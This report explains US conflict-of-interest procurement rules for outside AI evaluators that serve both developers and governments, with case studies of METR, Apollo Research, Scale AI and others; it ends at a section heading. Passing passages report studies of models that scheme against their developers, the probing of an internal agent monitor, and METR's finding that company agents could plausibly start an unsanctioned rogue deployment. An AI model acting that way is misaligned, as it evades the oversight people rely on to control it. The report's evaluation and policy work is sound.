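# Organizational Conflict-of-Interest Rules for AI Evaluators That Serve Both Developers and Governments

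## Who tests AI models, who pays the testers, and what a conflict of interest is

Organizational conflict-of-interest rules are the part of procurement law that deals with contractors that advise a government, or test something for it, while another of their clients or investments could be affected by the result. These contractors may be companies, universities or nonprofits. The chief American text is *Subpart 9.5* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US federal purchasing. The subpart covers nonprofit as well as commercial contractors and is not limited to any particular kind of purchase, although its worked examples concern such things as submarine powerplants, rocket fuels and lasers. Its short list of work in which conflicts are more likely to arise includes technical evaluations.

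Testing AI models is work of that kind. In this field, an evaluator is an outside organization, nonprofit or commercial, that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds and releases AI models. Several evaluators now work with both developers and governments. A government that relies on one of them has to ask whether the evaluator's dealings with developers could bias its findings and, if so, what to do about it.

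### What an evaluation produces

An AI evaluation produces evidence, sometimes in the form of a score, about what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on topics with both beneficial and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran roughly 30 leading models on it. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, expected the models to refuse questions with high risk and low benefit, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered questions even when they recognized them as potentially dangerous.

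Other evaluations produce a written argument. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, describes several kinds of work in its *Updates* for 2026. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release and reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports. One of its staff and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, a set of agents that runs without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

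"Plausibly" is a judgment, and another careful team with the same access might have picked a stronger or weaker word. Even a plain score depends on choices. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading developers, gives several examples: a small change in a prompt's wording can shift a model's result, a scoring method can have a bias that nobody has noticed, and a test can be too easy to give warning or too hard to detect a danger within reach. An evaluator could therefore make a model look better than it is without falsifying anything, by ending its search for problems a little early, perhaps without realizing it. Conflict rules matter for AI testing mainly because of this discretion.

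### Why developers and governments hire the same testers

Developers have their own test teams, but they also bring in outsiders, partly to check the in-house work. An outside assessor can re-run a developer's tests, examine whether they measure what the developer thinks they measure, or trace the reasoning from the results to a release decision. The Frontier Model Forum suggests repeating the relevant tests when a developer reports that a model falls just short of its threshold for autonomous AI research. Outsiders can also investigate the same question with their own methods, including deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards.

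Some of the work is closer to staffing, with developers hiring evaluators for specialist knowledge they lack, for example in classified fields, or for extra hands in a busy testing period. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these assessments have less to do with judging a developer's safety claims. Its account gives the customers' view, describing what member companies do or are considering without binding them to anything.

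Public promises have added to the demand for outside testing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 leaders of the largest AI companies called for slowing frontier development and committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

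Governments want an outside check on developers but often lack the people to build one. Scale AI made the DualChem test with the US government's AI testing center at the standards agency NIST. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company brought skill in building tests, while the government brought knowledge of the risks and the power to convene experts. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Fenkell also said new tests are needed because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, which means they do well on questions they have in effect already seen. A government therefore needs questions that no model has seen. Fenkell has a commercial interest in making more tests, and he offered to repeat the exercise in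 any field officials care about, but that interest doesn't invalidate his point about overused tests.

Developers and governments look for the same skills in evaluators, but the Frontier Model Forum observed in August 2025 that few outside organizations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Evaluators learn how the newest models behave largely by working with them, often before release, and developers decide who gets to do that. An evaluator with no developer ties would avoid one source of bias but might know too little to be worth hiring. This difficulty affects every rule on the subject, because much of what qualifies an evaluator to advise a government also gives the government reason to doubt its advice.

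### What counts as an organizational conflict of interest

The official definition stands in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 2*. An organizational conflict of interest (OCI) exists when, "because of other activities or relationships with other persons", any one of these conditions holds:

- the contractor is unable, or potentially unable, to give the government impartial assistance or advice;
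- its objectivity in doing the contract work "is or might be otherwise impaired";
- it has an unfair competitive advantage.

The regulation uses the word "person" for the contractor, which GW Law's guide to procurement law explains as "a person or company". The word also covers nonprofits.

The words "potentially" and "might" in the definition mean that nobody has to show a biased result. The definition concerns an organization's position, so an evaluator with a spotless record can have an OCI on the day it signs a contract, and identifying one does not accuse the evaluator of wrongdoing. The conflict must also come from the contractor's other activities or relationships. Sloppy testing by an evaluator with no outside ties is a different problem with different remedies. The first condition concerns advice to the government. An evaluator that worked only for developers could be badly compromised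 without having an OCI in the FAR's sense, because no agency would be relying on it under a contract.

An individual employee can also have a conflict of interest. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 3.11* defines a personal conflict of interest as a financial interest, personal activity or relationship that could impair an employee's ability to act impartially and in the government's best interest. Examples include shares, consulting work, research funding, gifts of travel and negotiations over a future job. The definition covers close relatives' finances but excludes trivial interests and diversified mutual funds. An engineer who tests a developer's model while owning stock in that developer has a clear personal conflict.

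Replacing the person usually resolves a personal conflict. Under Subpart 3.11, a contractor must collect a disclosure of interests when it assigns an employee to the task, keep anyone with an unresolved conflict off the task, and report violations to the contracting officer, the US official with authority to award the contract. These steps don't resolve an organizational conflict. Suppose the evaluator in the example replaces the engineer with a colleague who owns no stock. If the evaluator gets much of its income from the same developer, the colleague still works for an employer with a reason to keep that developer happy.

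Evaluators' own policies often cover personal and organizational conflicts of interest in a single list. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) includes a personal rule that takes individuals off any evaluation of an organization in which they have a financial interest. It also includes an organizational rule that Apollo will not accept ad hoc grants or investments from organizations it evaluates.

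The two sets of federal rules also differ in scope. Subpart 3.11 covers only employees who help an agency buy things, by planning purchases, drafting requirements, judging proposals or doing similar work, and its contract clause normally applies to contracts above $350,000. It probably covers a tester whose scores help an agency choose which model to buy, but probably doesn't cover one who measures a model's dangerous abilities for a public safety report. The OCI rules have no such restriction, so they matter more for AI evaluators.

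Lawyers sort OCIs into three types. Subpart 9.5 does not use their names, and speaks instead of two principles: preventing conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment, and preventing unfair competitive advantage. Congress used the names in a statute of December 2022, the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) sets out the definitions that three agencies proposed in January 2025 to carry out that law. The FAR text that took effect in March 2026 still has the older wording. In everyday terms the types are these:

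- **Impaired objectivity** arises when a contractor's judgment for the government could affect its own other interests, much as a home inspector who works for the buyer may go easy if most referrals come from the agent selling the house.
- **Biased ground rules** arise when a contractor helps write requirements or tests that the government will later apply to it or to its clients, as when a caterer drafts the specification for a school's lunch contract and then bids on it.
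- **Unequal access to information** arises when a contractor gains nonpublic information that gives it an unfair advantage elsewhere, as when a builder who keeps a town's files reads the rivals' prices before bidding on the new library.

Under the 2025 proposal, a contractor that knows an agency's needs well from earlier work there has a fair "natural advantage", and experience alone does not create an organizational conflict of interest (OCI). This matters for AI evaluation because experience in the field is scarce.

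### The known ties of seven evaluators

A developer can give an evaluator other things of value besides cash. Access to an unreleased model is valuable because the evaluator has little to evaluate without it. Developers also give evaluators free tokens or credits for running models, which can save them a large computing bill. A developer that invests in an evaluator gains a financial stake in it and sometimes a say in how it is run. Governments give evaluators contracts and grants, and also make agreements with them that don't require payment.

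The seven evaluators in the table are very different organizations. METR relies mainly on donations. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers. On January 20, 2026, it announced that it would leave its nonprofit sponsor and become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and gave growing market demand as a reason (Apollo Research, 2026). It now has a product team that builds tools for monitoring AI agents. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Transluce and FAR.AI are nonprofit research organizations, and AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on auditing AI developers.

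"Unknown" means that, as of early December 2026, the evaluators' statements and the reporting discussed in this section neither confirm nor rule out a tie. A month in brackets is the date of the statement or event an entry is based on.

| Evaluator | Cash from developers | Free model access or computing | Investment by developers | Government money | Other government agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
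| METR | None accepted (Nov 2026) | Access and free tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon (Nov 2026) | None; a nonprofit has no shares to sell (Nov 2026) | Funding from the UK's AI Security Institute; paid contract with the European AI Office (Nov 2026) | Member of NIST's AI consortium and a California cybersecurity task force; UK partnership (Nov 2026) |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks clients for market-rate fees (Nov 2025); amounts unknown | Limited access inside OpenAI for four months (Nov 2026) | Refuses it from organizations it evaluates (Nov 2025) | Unknown | Meetings with EU and UK officials (undated); formal agreements unknown |
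| Transluce | None from OpenAI for its current pilot (Nov 2026); others unknown | Model access, computing, devices and desks from OpenAI (Nov 2026) | None; nonprofit (Nov 2026) | Unknown | Governments use its tools (undated); formal agreements unknown |
| Scale AI | Sells testing to the private sector (Oct 2026); developers' share unknown | Unknown | Meta bought a large minority stake (June 2025) | Serves public-sector clients (Oct 2026); amounts unknown | Research agreement with CAISSI (announced Feb 2025) |
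| Goodfire | Unknown | Assessment agreement with OpenAI (Nov 2026); terms unknown | Anthropic joined a funding round (April 2025) | Unknown | Unknown |
| FAR.AI | Charges developers market rates where practical (undated); support from a developer-backed fund (Jan 2026) | Unknown | None; nonprofit (Jan 2026) | Unknown | Offers its services to governments and standards bodies (undated) |
| AVERI | None accepted (Aug 2026) | Credits from six companies (Aug 2026) | None; nonprofit (Aug 2026) | Unknown | Unknown |

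A developer can still influence an evaluator that refuses its cash. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI takes no money from frontier AI companies or their executives but accepts credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. METR describes its free tokens as "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Transluce reports in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 13, 2026) that its staff take no payment, but that OpenAI covers the computing and decides on each request for further access.

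A developer that gives an evaluator access can also reduce it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who were to spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them aligned or under control. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by December 4 Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for the team to reach a firm answer. Apollo's public complaint is some evidence that an evaluator can lose access and still criticize the developer. But an evaluator that hopes to test the developer's next model has a reason to be polite about the current one, whether or not the developer pays it.

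Evaluators disagree about whether to charge developers for testing. Apollo Research argues that testers deserve fair pay, as in older and larger industries, and it turns down work in which the fee depends on the result. FAR.AI argues in *We are committed to transparency* that free testing would subsidize private companies, though it offers discounts to nonprofits and public bodies. METR doesn't charge developers, and it calls independent funding crucial to choosing its own research directions. A market-rate fee is visible and leaves the evaluator owing nobody a favor, but it also makes the developer a customer the evaluator could lose. METR avoids that particular pressure, but few other evaluators could copy its approach, because it relies on donors who had committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

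Developers' money can also reach evaluators indirectly. FAR.AI had more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists among its supporters the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association. Whether that counts as developer money is a matter of judgment. METR has tried to limit indirect funding by refusing donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

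An investment is harder to undo than a fee. Meta paid a reported $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale AI, which now helps the US government build tests that could apply to Meta's models and those of its competitors. Scale's agreement with CAISI is a cooperative research and development agreement, not a procurement contract. A conflict of interest can also work against the company being tested. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which has now agreed to assess OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, so any bias would be toward harsher findings.

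The table has no column for two kinds of tie, the sale or supply of tools and the sharing of nonpublic access or information. Developers have used Transluce's systems to align models such as Claude 4, according to Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, and governments have used them too, so Transluce may later assess a model that its tools helped to shape. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that developers, governments and research groups sometimes give METR nonpublic access or proprietary material, which it sorts into six levels of confidentiality. Dealings with officials can be even less formal. Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* mentions meetings with people at the EU AI Office and the British institute but does not describe any contract.

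Most of these entries rely on what evaluators report about themselves. Their fee policies don't show how much of their budget comes from a single customer, which would be the most useful figure for judging impaired objectivity. METR comes closest to serving both developers and governments, since it assesses developers' models and has a paid government contract. However, it takes no cash from developers, and its contract is with a European body and falls outside the FAR.

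### An invented evaluator

An invented case with complete figures helps show how the rules work. The evaluator is a nonprofit with a yearly income of $12 million.

| Source of income | Amount per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $3 million | 25% |
| Developer B | $1 million | about 8% |
| Government contract | $4 million | about 33% |
| Grants | $4 million | about 33% |

The government asks this evaluator to write a test protocol and apply it to both developers' newest models. A protocol sets out the tasks a model must attempt, the test conditions, the scoring method, and the result that should cause concern.

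The two developers together pay as much as the government does, but developer A pays three times as much as developer B, so the evaluator depends more on A. If A left after a harsh report, the evaluator would lose a quarter of its income, compared with a twelfth if B left. A reader who trusted the evaluator to be firm with both companies might still wonder whether it would be as firm with A as with B.

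All three types of OCI are possible here. The results could affect customers who pay the evaluator $4 million a year, which could impair its objectivity. The evaluator also writes the protocol, so it chooses the standard its own customers must meet, and it may know from earlier paid work which tasks A's models handle well. To run the tests, it may need confidential details of both new models while it still works for each company's competitor.

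## Which government agreements the US conflict rules cover

The conflict-of-interest rules in Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) apply only to contracts, including those with nonprofits that the government largely funds. FAR Part 2 defines a contract as a relationship that obliges a seller to furnish supplies or services and the buyer to pay for them. That definition excludes grants and cooperative agreements. In the invented case, the government pays the evaluator $4 million a year under a contract. If it paid the same money as a grant, the rules would not apply, although the evaluator would still depend on developers A and B for a third of its income.

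### Contracts within the subpart

Nearly every federal contract for testing AI models falls within Subpart 9.5, which sets no minimum value and has no exemption for commercial services. The subpart lists four kinds of work as more likely to produce an OCI: technical evaluations, management support, consulting and other professional services, and systems engineering by a contractor that isn't responsible for the finished product. Whether measuring a model's knowledge of nerve agents counts as a "technical evaluation" makes little difference, because it is also a professional service and the list isn't exhaustive. A lawyer could argue that it doesn't count, since procurement officials often use the term to mean scoring the technical part of a bid.

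Subpart 9.5 makes an exception for purchases covered by an agency's own OCI statute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had such a statute since 1978, in section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act. Anyone who proposes to do research, evaluation or technical support for the commission must first disclose possible conflicts, whether the work is done under a "contract, agreement, or other arrangement". Congress can therefore write a conflict rule that doesn't depend on the type of agreement. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, appears to have no comparable statute.

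Subpart 9.5 consists mainly of instructions to contracting officers. The FAR has no standard OCI clause, so an evaluator's duties depend on what the contracting officer or the agency puts into its contract. Two agencies could hire the same evaluator for the same tests and impose quite different duties on it.

### From the 2011 proposal to the 2022 Act

The Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA, which jointly issue the FAR, proposed in April 2011 to rewrite its OCI rules and add more rules on unequal access to nonpublic information (FAR Case 2011-001; Federal Register, 2011). They withdrew the proposal in March 2021 because so much time had passed and circumstances might have changed, according to their later account in the Federal Register.

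Congress then took up the subject after reports that the consulting firm McKinsey had advised both the Food and Drug Administration and opioid makers. The Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act became law on December 27, 2022. It gave the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council (FAR Council), which oversees the FAR, 18 months to revise the rules. The Council had to define the three types of OCI and provide examples involving a contractor's relationships with public, private, domestic and foreign entities. It also had to write solicitation provisions and contract clauses that agencies could adapt, and require agencies to update their procedures.

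The Act also requires the revised FAR to let contracting officers consider any professional standards that already bind a contractor. This could matter to AI evaluators, who have only recently begun to write such standards, whereas accountants and lawyers have long had them.

The Act directs the FAR Council and, through it, the agencies. It places no direct duty on contractors, so an evaluator can't violate it. Its definitions don't enter the FAR until the Council issues a final rule.

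### The January 2025 proposal

The Council issued its response, FAR Case 2023-006, on January 15, 2025, more than six months after the deadline. It would move the OCI rules from Part 9, which covers contractor qualifications, to a new Subpart 3.12. Part 3 already covers business ethics and employees' personal conflicts of interest, and the three agencies considered it a better place for the rules.

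The proposal's larger change would be standard wording, in two solicitation provisions and three contract clauses that cover disclosure before and after award, mitigation plans, limits on future contracts and unequal access to information. A contracting officer could also list the kinds of client or industry relationship that might create conflicts. For a contract to test AI models, the list could obviously include paid work for AI developers. Every bidder would then have to disclose any such work and explain how it would handle any conflict. Under the current rules, bidders get such a list only if the contracting officer writes one unprompted.

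The proposal would also let agencies accept some risk. Past rulings in contract disputes expect the officer to find that safeguards have dealt with a conflict well enough. Under the proposal, the officer could accept an impaired-objectivity conflict, but not an unfair competitive advantage, if the risk to the work was low and manageable and the benefit of hiring that contractor outweighed it. This option suits a field with few qualified evaluators, since an agency could hire an evaluator with developer income and openly record that it knew about that income. But it would also make it easier for an agency in a hurry to call a serious conflict manageable.

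The new rules would cover less than the old ones in some respects. They would exempt purchases below the simplified acquisition threshold, which has generally been $350,000 since October 2025. Subpart 9.5 currently covers a $200,000 contract for a few weeks of model testing, but Subpart 3.12 would not. The proposal would also exempt commercial products and subcontracts for commercial services, though not commercial services the government buys directly. An evaluator that sold its ordinary testing service to a larger contractor could therefore be exempt from the new disclosure clauses.

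One set of examples in the proposal comes close to the situation of AI evaluators. In these examples, a regulatory agency hires a consulting firm whose employees also work for a company the agency regulates. CAISI is not a regulator, so the examples would not fit its contracts exactly. They would fit better if Congress gave an agency power to license or restrict AI models and that agency hired outside testers.

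### The FAR overhaul and the text now in use

Three months after the proposal, President Trump signed Executive Order 14275, which led to a rewrite of the entire FAR. The FAR Council divided the work into two phases. In the first, which began in May 2025, it posted model text for each part. Agencies could adopt this text through a class deviation, which is formal permission to depart from the codified FAR for a whole category of purchases. In the second, slower phase, which began in June 2026, the Council started publishing proposed rules for public comment.

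The Council posted its model text for Part 3 on September 11, 2025, without the proposed Subpart 3.12. *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a guide by the law firm Fox Rothschild, reports that the Council planned to issue an OCI policy later. The government's regulatory agenda of September 22 (Federal Register, 2025) still listed FAR Case 2023-006, so the Council had only postponed the case.

The formal proposal for Part 3 followed in June 2026. The changes to that part were mainly stylistic, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). In the same round, the Council folded seven older, unfinished cases on security and supply chains into its new Part 40. It did not fold the OCI case into Part 3, although it could have.

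Subpart 9.5 itself stayed in Part 9. The Council issued the model text for that part on August 21, 2025. *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025), a line-by-line comparison with the old version by the law firm Schwabe, includes a contents list that still has every section of Subpart 9.5, from the scope provision in 9.500 to the worked examples in 9.508. Fox Rothschild describes the changes to Part 9 as mostly minor and places most of them in Subpart 9.1, which covers whether a bidder is fit to receive a contract. The Council moved material on contractor teams and defense production pools into nonbinding guidance, but not the conflict rules. A contents list wouldn't show small edits within a section, but neither account suggests a substantive change to the OCI rules.

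Agencies therefore work from two versions of Part 9. The government's list of adoptions, *FAR Overhaul*, showed in July 2026 that 25 agencies had adopted the model text for that part, including the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and the Department of Homeland Security. The Commerce and Energy departments, two of the most likely buyers of AI testing, were not on the list for Part 9, although both had adopted the model text for several other parts. The list may be incomplete, because Wiley reported that virtually all agencies had adopted the model deviations. The difference probably matters little to an evaluator, since Subpart 9.5 appears in both versions under the same section numbers and neither contains Subpart 3.12.

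This could change soon. On September 18, 2026, the Council formally proposed its rewrite of Part 9 as FAR Case 2026-011, with comments due on October 19. Wiley noted in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* that the Council gave no date for a final rule but seemed to want to move quickly. An evaluator that signs a federal contract in 2027 should check which version of Part 9 its contracting officer is using.

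According to OMB (2026), the White House budget office, the overhaul also includes a comprehensive review, with public input and at least every four years, of rules that no statute requires. The OCI rules should survive in some form because the 2022 Act requires the FAR to address the subject, but the Council would have more freedom over details that the Act doesn't mention.

### CRADAs, and Scale AI's agreement with CAISSI

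Much of the government's work with AI evaluators takes place outside procurement contracts. Scale AI's agreement with CAISI is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which Congress created in the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 to let federal laboratories do joint research with outsiders. Both sides may contribute staff, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but only the partner may contribute money. By statute, a CRADA is not a procurement contract, so Subpart 9.5 doesn't apply to it.

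The statute's conflict-of-interest provision concerns government employees. Agencies that sign CRADAs must review their standards of conduct for cases such as a former employee negotiating an agreement with the old agency. The statute does not require the laboratory to ask whether its partner has clients or investors with a stake in the research. This omission makes sense for the partnerships Congress had in mind, in which a company helps develop a laboratory's invention because it hopes to sell the result. It makes less sense when the joint product is a test that the government may use to judge the company's investor.

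Meta bought its stake four months after Scale announced the agreement. Under a contract with the Commerce Department's usual OCI clause, Scale would have had to notify the contracting officer of any conflict the investment created. The CRADA statute imposed no such duty. CAISI could have written one into the agreement, since the parties to a CRADA negotiate its terms, but FedScoop's account mentions no conflict terms. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could not share details of its other work with the center.

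A CRADA may be less worrying than a contract. Scale's researchers worked on the chemistry test with the center's staff, who had a chance to notice any slanted questions. Fenkell also said that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. But officials will rely on the test when they make those decisions. If its design happened to favor one developer's models, it would mislead them as much as a test they had paid for.

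An agency can't simply choose the form of agreement with the fewest conflict rules. The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 requires a procurement contract when an agency's main purpose is to acquire services for the government's direct benefit or use. If CAISI wanted an evaluator only to run a fixed set of tests and report the scores, a contract would fit. Joint research into how to measure chemical risk fits a CRADA. Many evaluation projects combine both kinds of work, so officials have room to describe them either way.

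### Other transactions

An other transaction is an agreement that is not a procurement contract, grant, cooperative agreement or cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). An agency needs specific authority from Congress to use one. The Defense Department has this authority for research and prototypes, and used it in June 2025 for an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The department could also use an other transaction to hire an evaluator to build a prototype testing system.

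The FAR doesn't govern these agreements, so the official in charge negotiates any conflict terms case by case. That official could copy all of Subpart 9.5 into the agreement or omit conflict terms entirely. By statute, however, the Defense Department's prototype agreements are treated as procurements under the Procurement Integrity Act, which restricts the disclosure and acquisition of competitors' bid information and the agency's selection plans before an award. The Act addresses a narrow form of unequal access to information, but it doesn't address the conflict that arises when an evaluator's paying clients built the model it is testing.

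### Grants and cooperative agreements

With a grant, an agency supports work for a public purpose and mostly leaves the recipient to carry it out independently. A cooperative agreement has the same purpose, but the agency expects to be substantially involved. An agency might use either to support research on better methods for testing models.

The rules for both are in the government-wide grant regulations, Part 200 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Each agency must have a conflict-of-interest policy for its awards, and recipients must disclose potential conflicts in writing as that policy requires. How much an evaluator must disclose about its developer clients therefore depends on the agency.

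The grant regulations also use the term "organizational conflict of interest", but define it much more narrowly than the FAR does. A recipient has such a conflict when it can't be impartial, or appears unable to be, in buying something from its own parent, affiliate or subsidiary. An evaluator that spent grant money on computing from a sister company would have this conflict. An evaluator that used the grant to design tests while collecting fees from developer A would not, although the agency's general policy might still require it to disclose the fees.

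If a recipient breaks the terms of its award, the agency can withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs or end the award. These remedies apply to a conflict of interest only if the terms cover it.

### Consortium membership

Which conflict rules apply to a consortium's members depends on the legal form of their membership agreement. When NIST set up its AI consortium in late 2023, it required most members to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which is not a procurement contract. METR is a member, and so were several large developers when the consortium began. Membership therefore creates no duty under Subpart 9.5 to disclose clients or stay independent of them, even when evaluators and developers help prepare the same testing guidance.

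The FAR permits some similar arrangements in procurement. A contractor that writes complete specifications for a product normally can't then supply it, but the ban doesn't apply to companies that help an agency with specifications as industry representatives, provided government officials supervise and control the work. In the FAR's example, two toolmakers refine a specification on behalf of a trade institute and may still sell the tools. The drafters evidently trusted official supervision to limit the bias. The same argument could support an AI testing consortium, but only if the officials in charge know enough about the tests to overrule the members.

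The Defense Department also uses consortia to award other transaction agreements. Members' duties then come from the department's agreement with the consortium and any terms the consortium passes down.

### Agency clauses and federally funded research centers

The FAR has no standard OCI clause, so some agencies have written their own. The Commerce Department's purchasing rules include an OCI subpart, which contains the section *1309.507 Solicitation provisions and contract clauses*, and a standard clause, 1352.209-74. Under the clause's 2010 text, the contractor warrants that it has disclosed all relevant facts about possible OCIs and agrees to notify the contracting officer immediately if it discovers another after the award. The clause also covers subcontractors, parent companies and affiliates. The contracting officer can terminate the contract to avoid a conflict even if nobody is at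 fault. If the contractor hid the conflict, the department can terminate for default or seek to bar the contractor from government contracts.

If CAISI hired the invented evaluator under this clause, the evaluator would have to disclose its $4 million from developers at the start. It would also have to report a new developer client that created a conflict halfway through the work.

The Energy Department's counterpart is in *909.507 Solicitation provisions and contract clause* and the clause it prescribes, 952.209-72. The department uses this clause for advisory and assistance services, which would normally include expert advice on nuclear risks from AI models. The 2009 wording bars the contractor, for a number of years set by the contracting officer, from department work that stems directly from its earlier work. It also forbids the contractor to use the department's unpublished information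 for private purposes without written permission. An evaluator that learned from the department which nuclear questions are most sensitive would therefore need permission to use that knowledge in a commercial test for a developer.

The strictest duties fall on federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). Universities, nonprofits or companies run these centers under long-term government sponsorship, and the centers often have access to government and supplier data that ordinary contractors don't. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are FFRDCs. NIST sponsors one for cybersecurity, set up in 2014 and operated by the nonprofit MITRE.

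Section 35.017 of the FAR requires an FFRDC to work objectively and independently, be free from organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. An FFRDC also can't compete with private firms for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. In September 2026, the FAR Council proposed rewriting Part 35 along with other parts, so this wording could change too.

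These centers can be free from conflicts and still work with developers. Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024 to study the safe use of AI models in biological laboratories. The sponsoring agency decides what outside work a center may accept. The government lacks that control over an independent evaluator, whose other clients are ordinarily its own business until a contract makes them the government's concern.

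### Rules and enforcement by type of agreement

Competitors can help enforce the rules for procurement contracts by filing a bid protest, a legal challenge to an award. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) hears many of these protests, but for other types of agreement it usually considers only whether the agency should have used a procurement contract instead. Enforcing any conflict terms is then largely up to the agency that signed the agreement.

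| Type of agreement | Main conflict rule | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | FAR Subpart 9.5, through the terms of the solicitation and contract | Contracting officer; competitors through a bid protest |
| Commerce Department contract | Subpart 9.5 and, where included, clause 1352.209-74 | The same, with termination or debarment for concealment |
| Energy Department advisory contract | Subpart 9.5 and clause 952.209-72 | The same, with termination or disqualification from related work |
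| FFRDC sponsorship | FAR section 35.017 and the sponsoring agreement | Sponsoring agency |
| CRADA, such as Scale AI's with CAISSI | No OCI rule for the outside partner; conduct rules for federal employees; any negotiated terms | The laboratory and its parent agency |
| Consortium membership | The rules for the underlying agreement, a CRADA for most members of NIST's AI consortium | The agency, or the consortium's manager where one passes down the terms |
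| Other transaction | Negotiated terms; the Procurement Integrity Act for defense prototypes | The agency; the Justice Department for violations of the Act |
| Grant or cooperative agreement | Title 2, Part 200, and the agency's own conflict policy | Awarding agency, by withholding money or ending the award |

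## When income from developers could bias an evaluator's judgment

An evaluator that tests AI models under a federal contract has impaired objectivity if its findings could affect its other interests, such as the fees it earns from developers. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, contracting officers must examine the facts of each contract and use "common sense, good judgment, and sound discretion" to identify such conflicts. Most of the detail about what counts as a conflict comes from bid protests in which a losing bidder argued that an agency had overlooked the winner's conflict.

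GAO decided the best-known of these protests between 1995 and 2006. None involved AI, but GAO still applies the same test. Bloomberg Law's *Lockheed Unable to Show SAIC Conflict in Prototype Procurement* (2025) reported that in May 2025 GAO rejected Lockheed Martin's argument that a competitor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), had an impaired-objectivity conflict because of its work on another Air Force contract.

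GAO has never set out the test as a checklist, but its decisions depend on four questions:

- What judgment will the contractor give the government?
- How much discretion will it have in reaching that judgment?
- Which of its other interests could the judgment affect?
- How direct and how large would the effect be?

### Judgment and discretion

The fullest discussion of discretion is in GAO's *PURVIS Systems, Inc* (2004). The Navy had chosen Northrop Grumman, for about $17.8 million, to help plan and analyze sea exercises that tested equipment for finding submarines and mines. Northrop had made 12 of the 59 systems on the test list. The Navy official who chaired the evaluation board saw no conflict, because the contractor would only take measurements and "numbers are objective inherently".

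GAO read the work statement and disagreed, because all of the contractor's tasks involved judgment. The contractor would draft the test scenarios, recommend settings for the mine simulators, choose the measures of effectiveness, report its first impressions and assess how well the sensors had worked. GAO sustained the protest and recommended that the Navy get new conflict plans from both bidders, since the Navy had suggested that the protester's plan had similar gaps.

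An evaluator that chooses the questions, prompts and scoring method for testing an AI model is exercising the kind of judgment GAO found in the Navy contract. This is true even when its results are percentages, which make it easy to repeat the Navy's argument. An evaluator that runs a script written by government staff and reports the output unchanged has much less room for bias.

Some contractors do have little room for judgment. *Conflict and Intrigue in Government Contracts* (Szeliga, 2006), a guide for lawyers, distinguishes evaluating work from merely monitoring it. In a 2003 case, GAO saw no conflict when a contractor designed a quality program to monitor its own scheduled maintenance, because the contractor would not judge what maintenance was needed or how well it was done. Few AI safety tests would qualify as monitoring, because the tester usually has to decide how hard to try to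 elicit a dangerous ability before concluding that the model lacks it.

### Which interests count

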